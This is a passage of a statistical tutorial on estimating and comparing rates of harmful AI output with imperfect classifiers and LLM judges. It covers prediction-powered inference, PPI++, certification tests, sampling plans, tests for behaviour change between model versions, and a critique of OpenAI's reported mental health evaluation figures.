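The variance of the classifier's labels is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The variance of the differences between the panel's and the classifier's labels is 0.0544, which is the share of outputs on which they disagree (0.056) minus the square of the average difference (0.0016). The margin is 2.1 points, which is narrower than Rogan–Gladen's but wider than the margin from the expert labels alone.

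This happens because the classifier and the panel disagree on 5.6% of the outputs, while only 4% are harmful. PPI therefore replaces estimating one rare event with estimating a slightly less rare one. It would do better with a classifier whose mistakes were much rarer than harmful outputs.

PPI gives a valid interval for any classifier, however inaccurate, if two conditions hold. The labelled outputs must come from the same population as the rest, which a random sample ensures. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the classifier must also be independent of the labels used to correct it. A team that has tuned its judge's prompt on the 500 labelled outputs therefore needs newly labelled ones for the correction, as it would for a validation study.

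### PPI++ and the value of a flag

PPI counts every flag as a whole harmful output until the correction says otherwise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the classifier a weight, λ, that depends on how informative it is:

PPI++ estimate = expert rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the other outputs − flag rate in the labelled sample)

If the labelled sample happens to contain more flagged outputs than the rest, it probably contains too many harmful ones as well, so the formula lowers the estimate. With λ = 0 the method ignores the classifier, and with λ = 1 it is the same as PPI. The variance is lowest at

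λ = Cov(expert label, classifier label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(classifier label)]

where n is the number of labelled outputs. In the example, λ = 0.0288 / (1.053 × 0.0736) = 0.37. The panel would call 40% of flagged outputs harmful and 0.9% of unflagged ones, so a flag raises the chance of harm by 39 points rather than 100. The best weight is close to that 0.39.

The variance of PPI++ is that of the expert labels alone, multiplied by

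1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert and classifier labels. Here ρ² is 0.29, so the multiplier is 0.72 and the margin falls to 1.5 points. Getting the same margin without the classifier would take 500/0.72, or about 690, expert labels. The classifier is therefore worth about 39% more labels:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin | Expert labels alone that would give this margin |
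|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.7 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.8 points | 190 |
| PPI | 2.1 points | 330 |
| PPI++ | 1.5 points | 690 |

Scoring more outputs would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the classifier would improve the estimate only as much as 42% more expert labels would. A better classifier would help much more, especially one with fewer false alarms. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% would make it worth about 133% more labels, compared with only 68% for raising its sensitivity from 80% to 99%. The original classifier would also be worth more if harm were more common, about 121% more labels if half the outputs were harmful.

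An unlucky sample also affects the methods differently. The table shows the estimates if the 500 labelled outputs included 30 false alarms instead of 24, or 25 harmful outputs instead of 20 (with 20 of the 25 flagged). The weight in PPI++ stays at 0.37.

| Method | 30 false alarms | 25 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| PPI | 2.8% | 4.2% |
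| PPI++ | 3.6% | 4.7% |

About one sample in eight would contain at least 30 false alarms. That many wouldn't change the estimate from expert labels alone, but would lower the Rogan–Gladen estimate by two fifths. A surplus of harmful outputs would distort the estimate from expert labels alone, but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ is somewhat sensitive to both, and its weight balances them to keep the typical error low.

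Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that PPI++ does at least as well as the expert labels alone, but only as the samples grow large. With few labels, λ is poorly estimated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports Eyre and Madras's finding that PPI could do worse than human labels alone in very small samples. The paper describes evalstats, a software tool that requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports statistics based on LLM judges. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its PPI-based tests kept false positives at the intended level, while ordinary tests on the raw judge scores did not. A minimum of 15 is still far too low for rare harm. If 4% of outputs are harmful, more than half of all samples of 15 contain no harmful output.

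### The 2026 efficiency comparison

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order in the example holds more generally. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the classifier is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve without further information. A maximum likelihood estimate, which fits the rate, sensitivity and specificity jointly to all the data, reaches the same minimum.

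They then simulated 2,000 outputs with between 1% and 10% labelled. When sensitivity and specificity were equal and between 60% and 80%, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, so they don't cover harm as rare as 4%, though the formulas still apply at that rate.

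Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that one model won had these average widths:

| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 96 percentage points wide excludes almost no possible values of the true share. The uncorrected judge's intervals were less reliable, and for some pairs they missed the true share in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

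The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, too low to add much, and with so few labels, the error from estimating the weight may have been larger than the benefit. Some judges may therefore not be worth using even with PPI++, which is the best way to use one.

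Many classifiers give a graded score, and reducing it to a yes-or-no label discards information. For graded scores, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average expert label at each score, then averaging those estimates over all the outputs. PPI++ assumes that the average expert label rises linearly with the score. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the PPI++ intervals remained valid when the relationship was curved but were wider than necessary.

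### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. Before testing, the researcher sets the probability of certifying an unsafe model, usually at 5%.

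The test first converts the limit into a flag rate. Suppose the limit in the running example is 6%. A model exactly at the limit would have an apparent rate of

0.05 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 9.5%

The test then subtracts an allowance for chance:

1.645 × √(0.095 × 0.905/9,500 + 0.06² × 0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.94² × 0.05 × 0.95/480) = 0.018

The first term under the square root accounts for sampling error in the apparent rate, and the others account for uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. The model passes if its apparent rate is below 9.5% − 1.8% = 7.7%. Its apparent rate is 8%, so it fails, even though its expert-judged rate is two percentage points below the limit.

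If the classifier's error rates were known exactly, only the first term would remain. The allowance would shrink to 0.5 points, the threshold would rise to 9.0%, and the model would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference in performance the "Oracle Gap". Here it is large enough to make the classifier a hindrance, because an ordinary test on the 500 expert labels would pass the model. Over many repetitions, the tests would certify this model roughly this often:

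| Test | Chance of certifying the model |
|---|---|
| Noisy but Valid | 40% |
| Expert labels alone | 60% |
| PPI++ | 80% |
| Noisy but Valid with known error rates | nearly 100% |

Feng and colleagues prove exactly when their test outperforms one based on human labels alone. It needs a better judge when failures are rarer, and the example classifier is not nearly good enough.

The paper's theorem limits the risk of false certification to 5% plus an extra amount that shrinks with the square roots of the numbers of scored outputs, expert-positive labels and expert-negative labels. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper claims, and with only 20 expert-positive labels, the extra amount could matter. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the labelled sample is extremely small, and suggest exact binomial limits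 for such cases.

They tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety. In the first two, the failures were mistakes by small language models used as toxicity classifiers, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the third, the failures were unsafe replies by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, and two Llama models were the judges. False certifications stayed at about 5% for every method. With a good judge, the noisy test passed acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone did. PPI usually did better than the noisy test, especially with poor judges, but no practical method performed nearly as well as the version with known error rates. On the toxic comments, combining several prompts gave the judge higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than either single prompt.

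### Modelling the errors or using PPI

Feng and colleagues concede that their test is usually less powerful than PPI, but argue that sensitivity and specificity are more informative than a PPI correction. A correction of −4 points, for example, could come from 4 misses and 24 false alarms or from 14 misses and 34 false alarms. These two rates distinguish the cases, which helps a team choose a judge, decide what to fix and plan the number of labels. The team should use separate labels to choose its judge, since picking the best performer on the certification sample makes false certification more likely.

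Lee and colleagues give a stronger reason, which applies when the rate of harm in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the data being measured. Suppose the 500 labels come from a balanced test set, half of it harmful. The classifier flags 42.5% of that set, so the average difference between expert and classifier is +7.5 points. PPI would add this to the apparent rate of 8% and give an estimate of 15.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 4%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harm is. This assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both sets, which often fails when the test set contains unusually blatant harm.

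PPI makes no assumption about how the classifier errs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* chose PPI for evalstats partly because it treats the judge as a black box and extends easily to familiar statistical tests. PPI also works with graded scores, which have no direct equivalent of sensitivity and specificity.

If the 500 labels come from a random sample of the outputs under study, the researchers can use them both to estimate the rate with PPI++ and to report the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan–Gladen gives a wide interval, so it is mainly useful when the labels have to come from somewhere else.

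*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Noisy but Valid*, tries to combine the benefits of both approaches. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labelled sample. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, it lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% on the toxic comments and the safety data. A version that also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the safety data when labels were scarce.

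A 30% drop in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, which is a worthwhile but not dramatic gain. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels. It also shows that when failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate distorts the estimate far more than a wrong sensitivity does, as in the Rogan–Gladen example.

### Choosing which outputs the experts see

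All the margins so far assume a random sample, which is a poor use of experts' time when harm is rare. Of 500 random outputs, about 460 are unflagged, and the experts would find only four harmful ones among them. Showing the experts more of the flagged outputs provides more information from the same number of ratings.

The overall rate is a weighted sum of the rates among flagged and unflagged outputs:

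π = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.0087 = 0.04

The ideal number of labels for each group is proportional to its share of outputs times the standard deviation of its expert labels. This product is 0.08 × 0.49 for the flagged group and 0.92 × 0.093 for the unflagged group, so of 500 expert labels, about 157 (31%) should go to flagged outputs and 343 to unflagged ones. The margin of error falls to 1.1 points, about what 1,200 random expert labels would give without the classifier.

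The experts would find about 63 harmful outputs among the 157 and three among the 343. A plain count gives 66/500, or 13%, so the counts need weighting, as in the earlier validation example. Each output's weight is one divided by its probability of selection: 800/157, or 5.1, for a flagged output and 9,200/343, or 26.8, for an unflagged one. The estimate is then

(63 × 5.1 + 3 × 26.8) / 10,000 = 4.0%

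*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses weights in this way after showing raters a fixed number of responses for each of the judge's verdicts. It doesn't report raw accuracy on that sample, because the figure would mostly reflect the sampling. Precision can be reported directly from the sample, because including more flagged items doesn't change the share that raters confirm.

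Experts who saw only flagged outputs would find the 3.2% of outputs that are both flagged and harmful, but their labels would not show how much harm the classifier had missed. Weighting cannot fix this, because the unflagged outputs would have had no chance of selection. Even finding no harm among the 343 unflagged outputs would be weak evidence that the classifier had missed none. The upper 95% limit on the rate of harm among unflagged outputs would be about 3/343, or 0.87%, which is high enough to be consistent with all 80 harmful outputs that the classifier missed.

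The few misses that experts find can have a large effect on the corrected rate. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that can use software tools, a human rater checked 83 Portuguese responses, sampled according to the automated judge's verdicts. The judge had put 8.57% of 16,822 responses in a category called the "say-do gap". Weighting the human labels raised this to 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. More than half of the 12.89% comes from two responses that the judge had labelled as plain compliance with the harmful request. That category makes up about 86% of all responses, but only 24 of the 83 rated responses came from it, so each one had a large weight.

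Researchers with graded scores can vary each item's probability of selection with its score instead of dividing items into two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this with a machine-learning score, then divides each label by the item's probability of selection. It also weights items by views, so a violating post with a million views counts more than one with ten. Because an LLM supplies the labels, researchers still need to check the resulting rates against expert labels.

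Teams often choose what to label next based on what they have just found. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, show how to keep the estimates valid when a platform chooses model comparisons this way. The platform has to record the probability of each choice when making it, and use those probabilities as weights. They also prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect. Rare events remain difficult, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests another adaptive method, reports that the method's intervals missed the true value far too often on a data set of rare events.

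Researchers who choose a sampling plan in advance can also calculate how many labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for PPI and PPI++. For a margin of one point in the running example, the panel would need to rate about 1,475 random outputs without the classifier, 1,090 with PPI++, or 620 with the ideal mix of flagged and unflagged outputs. The last figure depends on knowing the rates in each group beforehand, so a small pilot sample is worth the effort.

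### Errors in the panel's labels

Every method described here reproduces the panel's errors, because each one estimates the rate the panel would report if it rated every output. In an earlier example, the panel mislabelled 2.8% of outputs and so called 6.6% of them harmful when 4% were. Expert labels alone, Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ would all converge on 6.6%, and more labels would only narrow the interval around that figure.

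The Rogan–Gladen formula could also correct the panel's rate. If the panel's sensitivity and specificity are both 97.2%, (0.0658 + 0.972 − 1) / 0.944 recovers the 4%. But this requires measuring the panel's accuracy against a better reference, which may not exist for contested judgements. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate, and that statistical validity shouldn't be mistaken for moral correctness.

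Whether a model passes also depends on the rule for combining the experts' ratings. With a limit of 6%, the model in the earlier three-rater example would pass under majority vote (5%) but fail if one rater were enough (10%), no matter how many outputs the experts rated.

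## Deciding whether a model's behaviour has changed

Suppose a developer updates the model in the running example. The panel would call 4% of the old version's outputs harmful, and the classifier flags 8% of them. The panel would also call 4% of the new version's outputs harmful, but the new version writes differently. For example, it no longer repeats a user's insult when declining to join in, so fewer of its harmless replies trigger the classifier. Specificity rises from 95% to 97.5%, sensitivity stays at 80%, and the apparent rate becomes

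0.80 × 0.04 + 0.025 × 0.96 = 5.6%

The classifier flags 30% fewer outputs, although the model is exactly as harmful as before. With 10,000 outputs from each version, the drop is nearly seven standard errors, so any significance test on the scores would find a significant drop in flagged outputs.

Correcting the new rate with the old error rates makes the mistake larger:

(0.056 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.8%

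The corrected rate for the old version is 4%, so the developer would announce a fivefold fall in harm that did not happen. A similar shift can hide a real improvement. If the expert-judged rate halved to 2% while specificity fell from 95% to about 93.5%, the apparent rate would stay at 8%.

In both cases, the classifier's error rates changed because the texts changed, not because the classifier drifted. It still gives the same text the same score, so scores on an anchor set wouldn't change, and cross-scoring stored outputs would reproduce the same figures.

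### Error rates borrowed from another model

Fiedler derives the size of this mistake. If researchers correct one model's rate with error rates measured on another, the result is off by

bias = [π × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here π is the expert-judged rate for the model under study, each difference is that model's error rate minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed error rates. In the example, the bias is −0.96 × 0.025 / 0.75, or −3.2 percentage points, so an expert-judged rate of 4% is estimated as 0.8%.

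Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. In one set, the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in J grew. At the largest difference, it was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++, which used labels from both models, had coverage close to 95% throughout. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing error rates.

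In a test with real models, the shared correction pointed in the wrong direction. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was in fact more accurate by 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points:

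| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, so the warning sign did appear. The shared correction was so far off because it used one set of error rates for both models. The false-alarm term then cancels out of their difference, and the correction only divides the raw gap by J. Dividing −0.127 by 0.38 gives about −0.33. When J is positive, this division can enlarge a gap with the wrong sign but cannot reverse it.

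PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead about three times too large, and its interval excluded the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to 0.090 to 0.195, which still excluded the true value. A second judge produced almost the same PPI++ estimate from the same labelled questions. Since PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight, the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma.

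The shared correction can also be wrong when the warning sign is absent. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, with a true gap of +0.003, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

In the running example, J rises only from 0.75 to 0.775. If each version has 500 labelled outputs, of which only 20 are harmful, the estimated difference in J would have a margin of error of about ±0.25. Comparing specificity alone works better because it uses the 480 harmless outputs from each version, but it would still detect the change only about half the time.

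Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied this problem in successive versions of AI coding agents. The agents tried to fix 250 software bugs, and automated tests determined whether each fix worked. Three LLM judges read the fixes without running them. Correcting the next version's score with the judges' error rates on the previous version made the comparison between versions less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

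On the same bugs, the judges also accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in a later check with agents built on different software. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like correct work, but the study doesn't establish the cause. It also doesn't show that toxicity classifiers behave this way, though they could similarly miss more harmful output from a new model that expresses harmful ideas more politely.

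### Rating both versions on the same prompts

The most direct way to avoid borrowed error rates is to have experts label outputs from both versions. Both versions answer the same prompts, so that neither looks worse just because it received more provocative ones. One frozen classifier scores all the answers. Experts rate both answers to a random subset of the prompts, with the answers shuffled and the version names removed. They should rate the older version's answers again even if labels from last year exist, because the panel's standards may have changed since then.

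A classifier that runs on a provider's servers is hard to keep unchanged. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that specifying the classifier's model name doesn't rule out an unannounced change unless the provider also returns an identifier for the exact system that answered. Scoring both versions' answers in one run and in random order helps, because any change in the classifier during the run then affects both about equally. Using a newer judge for the newer outputs mixes changes in the judge with changes in the model being tested. When Zhang and Yang switched to a newer Gemma judge, the top 30% of research proposals changed by 35 percentage points more than when they ran the same version twice.

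For each prompt, researchers subtract the old version's label from the new version's, with harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. The PPI estimate of the change is then

change = average of (new flag − old flag) on the unlabelled prompts + average of [(new expert label − old expert label) − (new flag − old flag)] on the labelled prompts

Suppose experts rate both answers to 500 of 10,000 prompts, and the sample matches the full set:

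| Labelled answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts call harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Classifier flags | 40 | 28 |

The flag rate falls by 2.4 points on both the labelled and the unlabelled prompts, but the experts see no change. The correction is therefore 0 − (−2.4), or +2.4 points, which removes the false improvement and brings the estimated change to zero. This method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity.

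PPI++ again gives the classifier a weight, λ:

change = expert change on the labelled prompts + λ × (flag change on the unlabelled prompts − flag change on the labelled prompts)

The precision depends on how often the same prompts cause trouble for both versions. Suppose 12 of the 500 prompts get a harmful answer from both versions, eight from only the old one and eight from only the new one. If the classifier's errors on the two answers to a prompt are unrelated, the margins are:

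| Method | Approximate 95% margin for the change |
|---|---|
| Experts alone, 500 different prompts for each version | 2.4 points |
| Experts alone, the same 500 prompts | 1.6 points |
| Paired PPI | 2.6 points |
| Paired PPI++ | 1.4 points |

Using the same prompts for both versions helps more than using the classifier does. Here, PPI++ gives the same precision as having about 21% more labels, compared with 39% when estimating a single rate. The gain is smaller because part of the classifier's usefulness comes from recognising prompts that cause both versions to fail, and those prompts cancel out of the difference.

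Li found an even smaller benefit for the coding agents. With 80 labelled tasks, the interval was 14.9 points wide without a judge, 14.2 with PPI++ and 19.8 with plain PPI. Labelling more of the tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't narrow it either. With only 20 labelled tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time instead of 95%. Li suggests 40 as a rough minimum, but many more are needed when harm is rare, because 40 prompts may not produce a single harmful answer.

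### Generating several answers to each prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in five, a single answer will be harmless 80% of the time, but ten answers will all be harmless only 11% of the time. If the answer to a prompt goes from harmless to harmful after an update, the change may therefore be due only to this variation.

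In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured the effect by collecting ten answers to each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions from each version of a model. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but by Cacioli's criterion the newer version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. Similarly, a harm rate could stay at 4% while the harm moved from insults to dangerous medical advice, which is a good reason to report changes by category.

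Cacioli also compared the two versions using a single answer to each question. This missed 42% of the questions that the ten answers had classed as reliably changed. A quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable. (The abstract calls this a quarter of the unchanged questions, but the counts imply about 5% of those.)

The criterion for a reliable change, a difference of at least two correct answers in ten, was too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. A model that gets a question right half the time in both versions would meet it by chance about 50% of the time. In 95% of simulations that shuffled the version labels, no more than 229 Llama questions appeared to improve, compared with 321 in the real data. Some questions probably improved and others probably got worse, but fewer than the percentages suggest.

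Running the old version twice and comparing the results is a simple safeguard, because any apparent change between the runs shows how much the answers vary without an update. A bootstrap should resample whole prompts, including every answer from both versions. Experts can rate one randomly chosen answer per version while the classifier scores them all.

### Deciding how large a change matters

A non-significant result does not show that a model's behaviour is stable, because there may have been too little data to detect a change. If experts rated only 100 pairs of answers and the rate of harm doubled from 4% to 8%, a test would miss the change about two times in three. A team could therefore make a finding of "no significant increase in harm" more likely by collecting very little data.

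To show stability, the team has to state before the test how large a change would matter, then check whether the interval rules out a change that large. In the paired example, the PPI++ interval runs from −1.4 to +1.4 points. If the smallest change that matters is two points, the whole interval lies within the acceptable range, and the team can reasonably call the model stable. If a one-point change matters, the same data can't show whether the model is stable.

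Li gives a formula that also shows how many prompts the experts need to cover. Without help from a classifier, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest change that matters and d is the share of prompts on which the experts' labels for the two versions differ. The 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Suppose the rate rises from 4% to 6% because 3.6% of prompts go from harmless to harmful and 1.6% go the other way. Then d is 5.2%, and experts need to rate both answers to about 1,010 prompts. Detecting a rise to 5% takes about 3,300 prompts, since halving Δ nearly quadruples the number in most cases and d falls only slightly.

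Small test sets therefore leave many comparisons undecided even with perfect labels. On the 250 bugs in Li's study, the automated tests showed a clear improvement in 9 of 20 version pairs and were inconclusive for the other 11. The LLM judges' labels sometimes showed a clear change where the tests did not. When one agent's developers changed its software and settings together, the tests showed a change in success rate of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. Two judges' labels showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

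### Testing continuously with a betting score

A developer may update a model many times, and an outside auditor may have access only through an API. Waiting for thousands of expert ratings after every update isn't practical. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for behavioural change that uses only classifier scores and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

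The test works like the betting method for detecting drift in a judge, except that the bet is now that the model has changed. Both versions answer each new prompt, and the classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the versions, but it never sees the current answers before betting on them. The betting score for one prompt is

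S = [1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)] / exp(ε)

As in that method, the bettor's wealth starts at 1, and the test ends with an alarm if it reaches 20. After every prompt, the bettor multiplies the wealth by S. For example, if φ gives 0.1 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, and ε is 0.0038, then S is about 1.195. Seventeen such bets in a row would trigger the alarm.

The ε is a tolerance for small changes, measured as the largest difference in the average value of φ that any permitted network could detect between the versions. If the true difference is no more than ε, no bet can increase the expected wealth, so the 5% limit on false alarms still applies. For a different limit, the alarm threshold is one divided by the acceptable false-alarm probability.

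Richter and colleagues tried this with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and toxicity scores from Perspective. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on unsafe replies, saving ten increasingly altered copies of each. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama copies closest to the original. It needed fewer answers to detect changes in copies that had been altered more. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

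They also tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks to see whether unrelated training would affect toxicity. Average toxicity rose. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the difference produced by changing the sampling settings, the test detected a change in all five tuned models. At much higher tolerances, it stopped detecting these changes. Perspective scored one of the models, tuned on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, as more toxic than a model tuned to refuse less.

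The tolerance, ε, is hard to set because it isn't measured in percentage points of harm. It can also hide changes in the scores that are larger than the tolerance. In the false improvement above, if the classifier reports only yes or no and its errors on the two answers are unrelated, a test using the best possible bet would typically raise an alarm after about 1,000 prompts with ε at zero. With ε at 0.0038, the tolerance would subtract more than that bet gains on average, so the test would usually never raise an alarm. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects larger changes only when the network can keep betting at a profit, which isn't possible here.

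An alarm means that the scores have changed, but the behaviour of interest may not have. In the false improvement, an alarm after 1,000 prompts would correctly detect a change in scores, even though the model would be no safer. Richter and colleagues warn that with an imperfect classifier, the cause may be a change in some unrelated behaviour. The test also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. After an alarm, experts should therefore rate both versions' answers to a fresh random sample of prompts. They also need to rate answers occasionally when there is no alarm, since a model can become more harmful without its scores changing.

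*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses true labels in the alarm. In each round, the method uses the PPI++ formula to combine a small batch with true labels and a larger batch with only automated labels. The alarm sounds when a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the automated labels are. If experts supply the true labels, the tolerance can be set in percentage points of expert-judged harm.

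This method needs experts in every round. It also tracks the average since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a recent deterioration. After ten months at 4% and two at 10%, the average would be only 5%.

### OpenAI's mental health update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that on difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% in an automated evaluation. It also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% fewer undesired responses.

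These figures are on different scales. A rise from 27% to 92% compliance means that noncompliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, which is a fall of 89%. The same conversion for the other two areas gives:

| Subject | Automated compliance, August to October GPT-5 | Fall in noncompliant responses | Experts' fall in undesired responses, GPT-4o to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% (n = 677) |
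| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% (n = 507) |

The baselines also differ. The automated evaluation compared the October model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, while the experts compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) also uses the August version as the baseline for its safety evaluations, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison with GPT-4o.

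A rough calculation shows how much the baseline could matter. If the experts had also judged 8% of the October model's responses undesirable, a 39% fall from GPT-4o would imply a rate of about 13% for GPT-4o. The August GPT-5 would then have given undesirable responses more than five times as often as GPT-4o on psychosis and mania, and nearly ten times as often on emotional reliance. That is possible, but the experts and the automated evaluation may also have used different prompts or standards. The self-harm figures are easier to reconcile, at 19% for GPT-4o and 23% for the August GPT-5.

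Disagreement among the experts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of responses. If each expert were wrong at random 15% of the time, two of them would agree on about 75%. Errors at that rate would make a true fall from 73% to 8% look like a relative fall of 69%, still far more than 39%.

The choice of prompts could have inflated the improvement in the automated evaluation. OpenAI selected more than 1,000 conversations in each area because they were likely to produce undesired responses. If the August model's own failures guided that selection, some improvement would have appeared without an update. For example, a model that fails half the time on every prompt scores 0% on the prompts it has just failed, but would score about 50% if it answered them again. Generating new answers from the August model after choosing the prompts would remove this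 effect.

OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and track its performance. The update may therefore have improved the features rewarded by the automated evaluation more than the broader qualities that clinicians look for. OpenAI doesn't report the automated evaluation's sensitivity or specificity on either version, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

OpenAI estimates that noncompliant responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from the August baseline by 65% for both mental health and self-harm conversations, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates depend on automated detection of rare conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

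All the evidence suggests an improvement. The experts' ratings support the claim that the October model handled difficult conversations better than GPT-4o. They don't show how much the update improved on the August GPT-5. To measure that, clinicians would need to rate the August and October answers to the same prompts without knowing which was which.

### Combining scores with expert ratings

When classifier scores and blinded expert ratings both show a change in the same direction, the behaviour has very probably changed. The estimate of its size should come from the expert ratings or from paired PPI++, because the classifier's errors can make the change look larger or smaller than it is. A fall in the raw classifier rate from 8% to 5.6% could accompany a fall in harm of either one or two percentage points.

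If the classifier's scores change but the experts see no difference, the conclusion depends on the width of the interval around the experts' estimate. If the interval is narrow enough to rule out any change that matters, the model has probably changed in style or in some other feature that the classifier responds to. Comparing the classifier's specificity on the two versions may show what happened. If the interval is wide, the change in scores is a reason to collect more ratings before concluding that the model's behaviour has improved or stayed the same.

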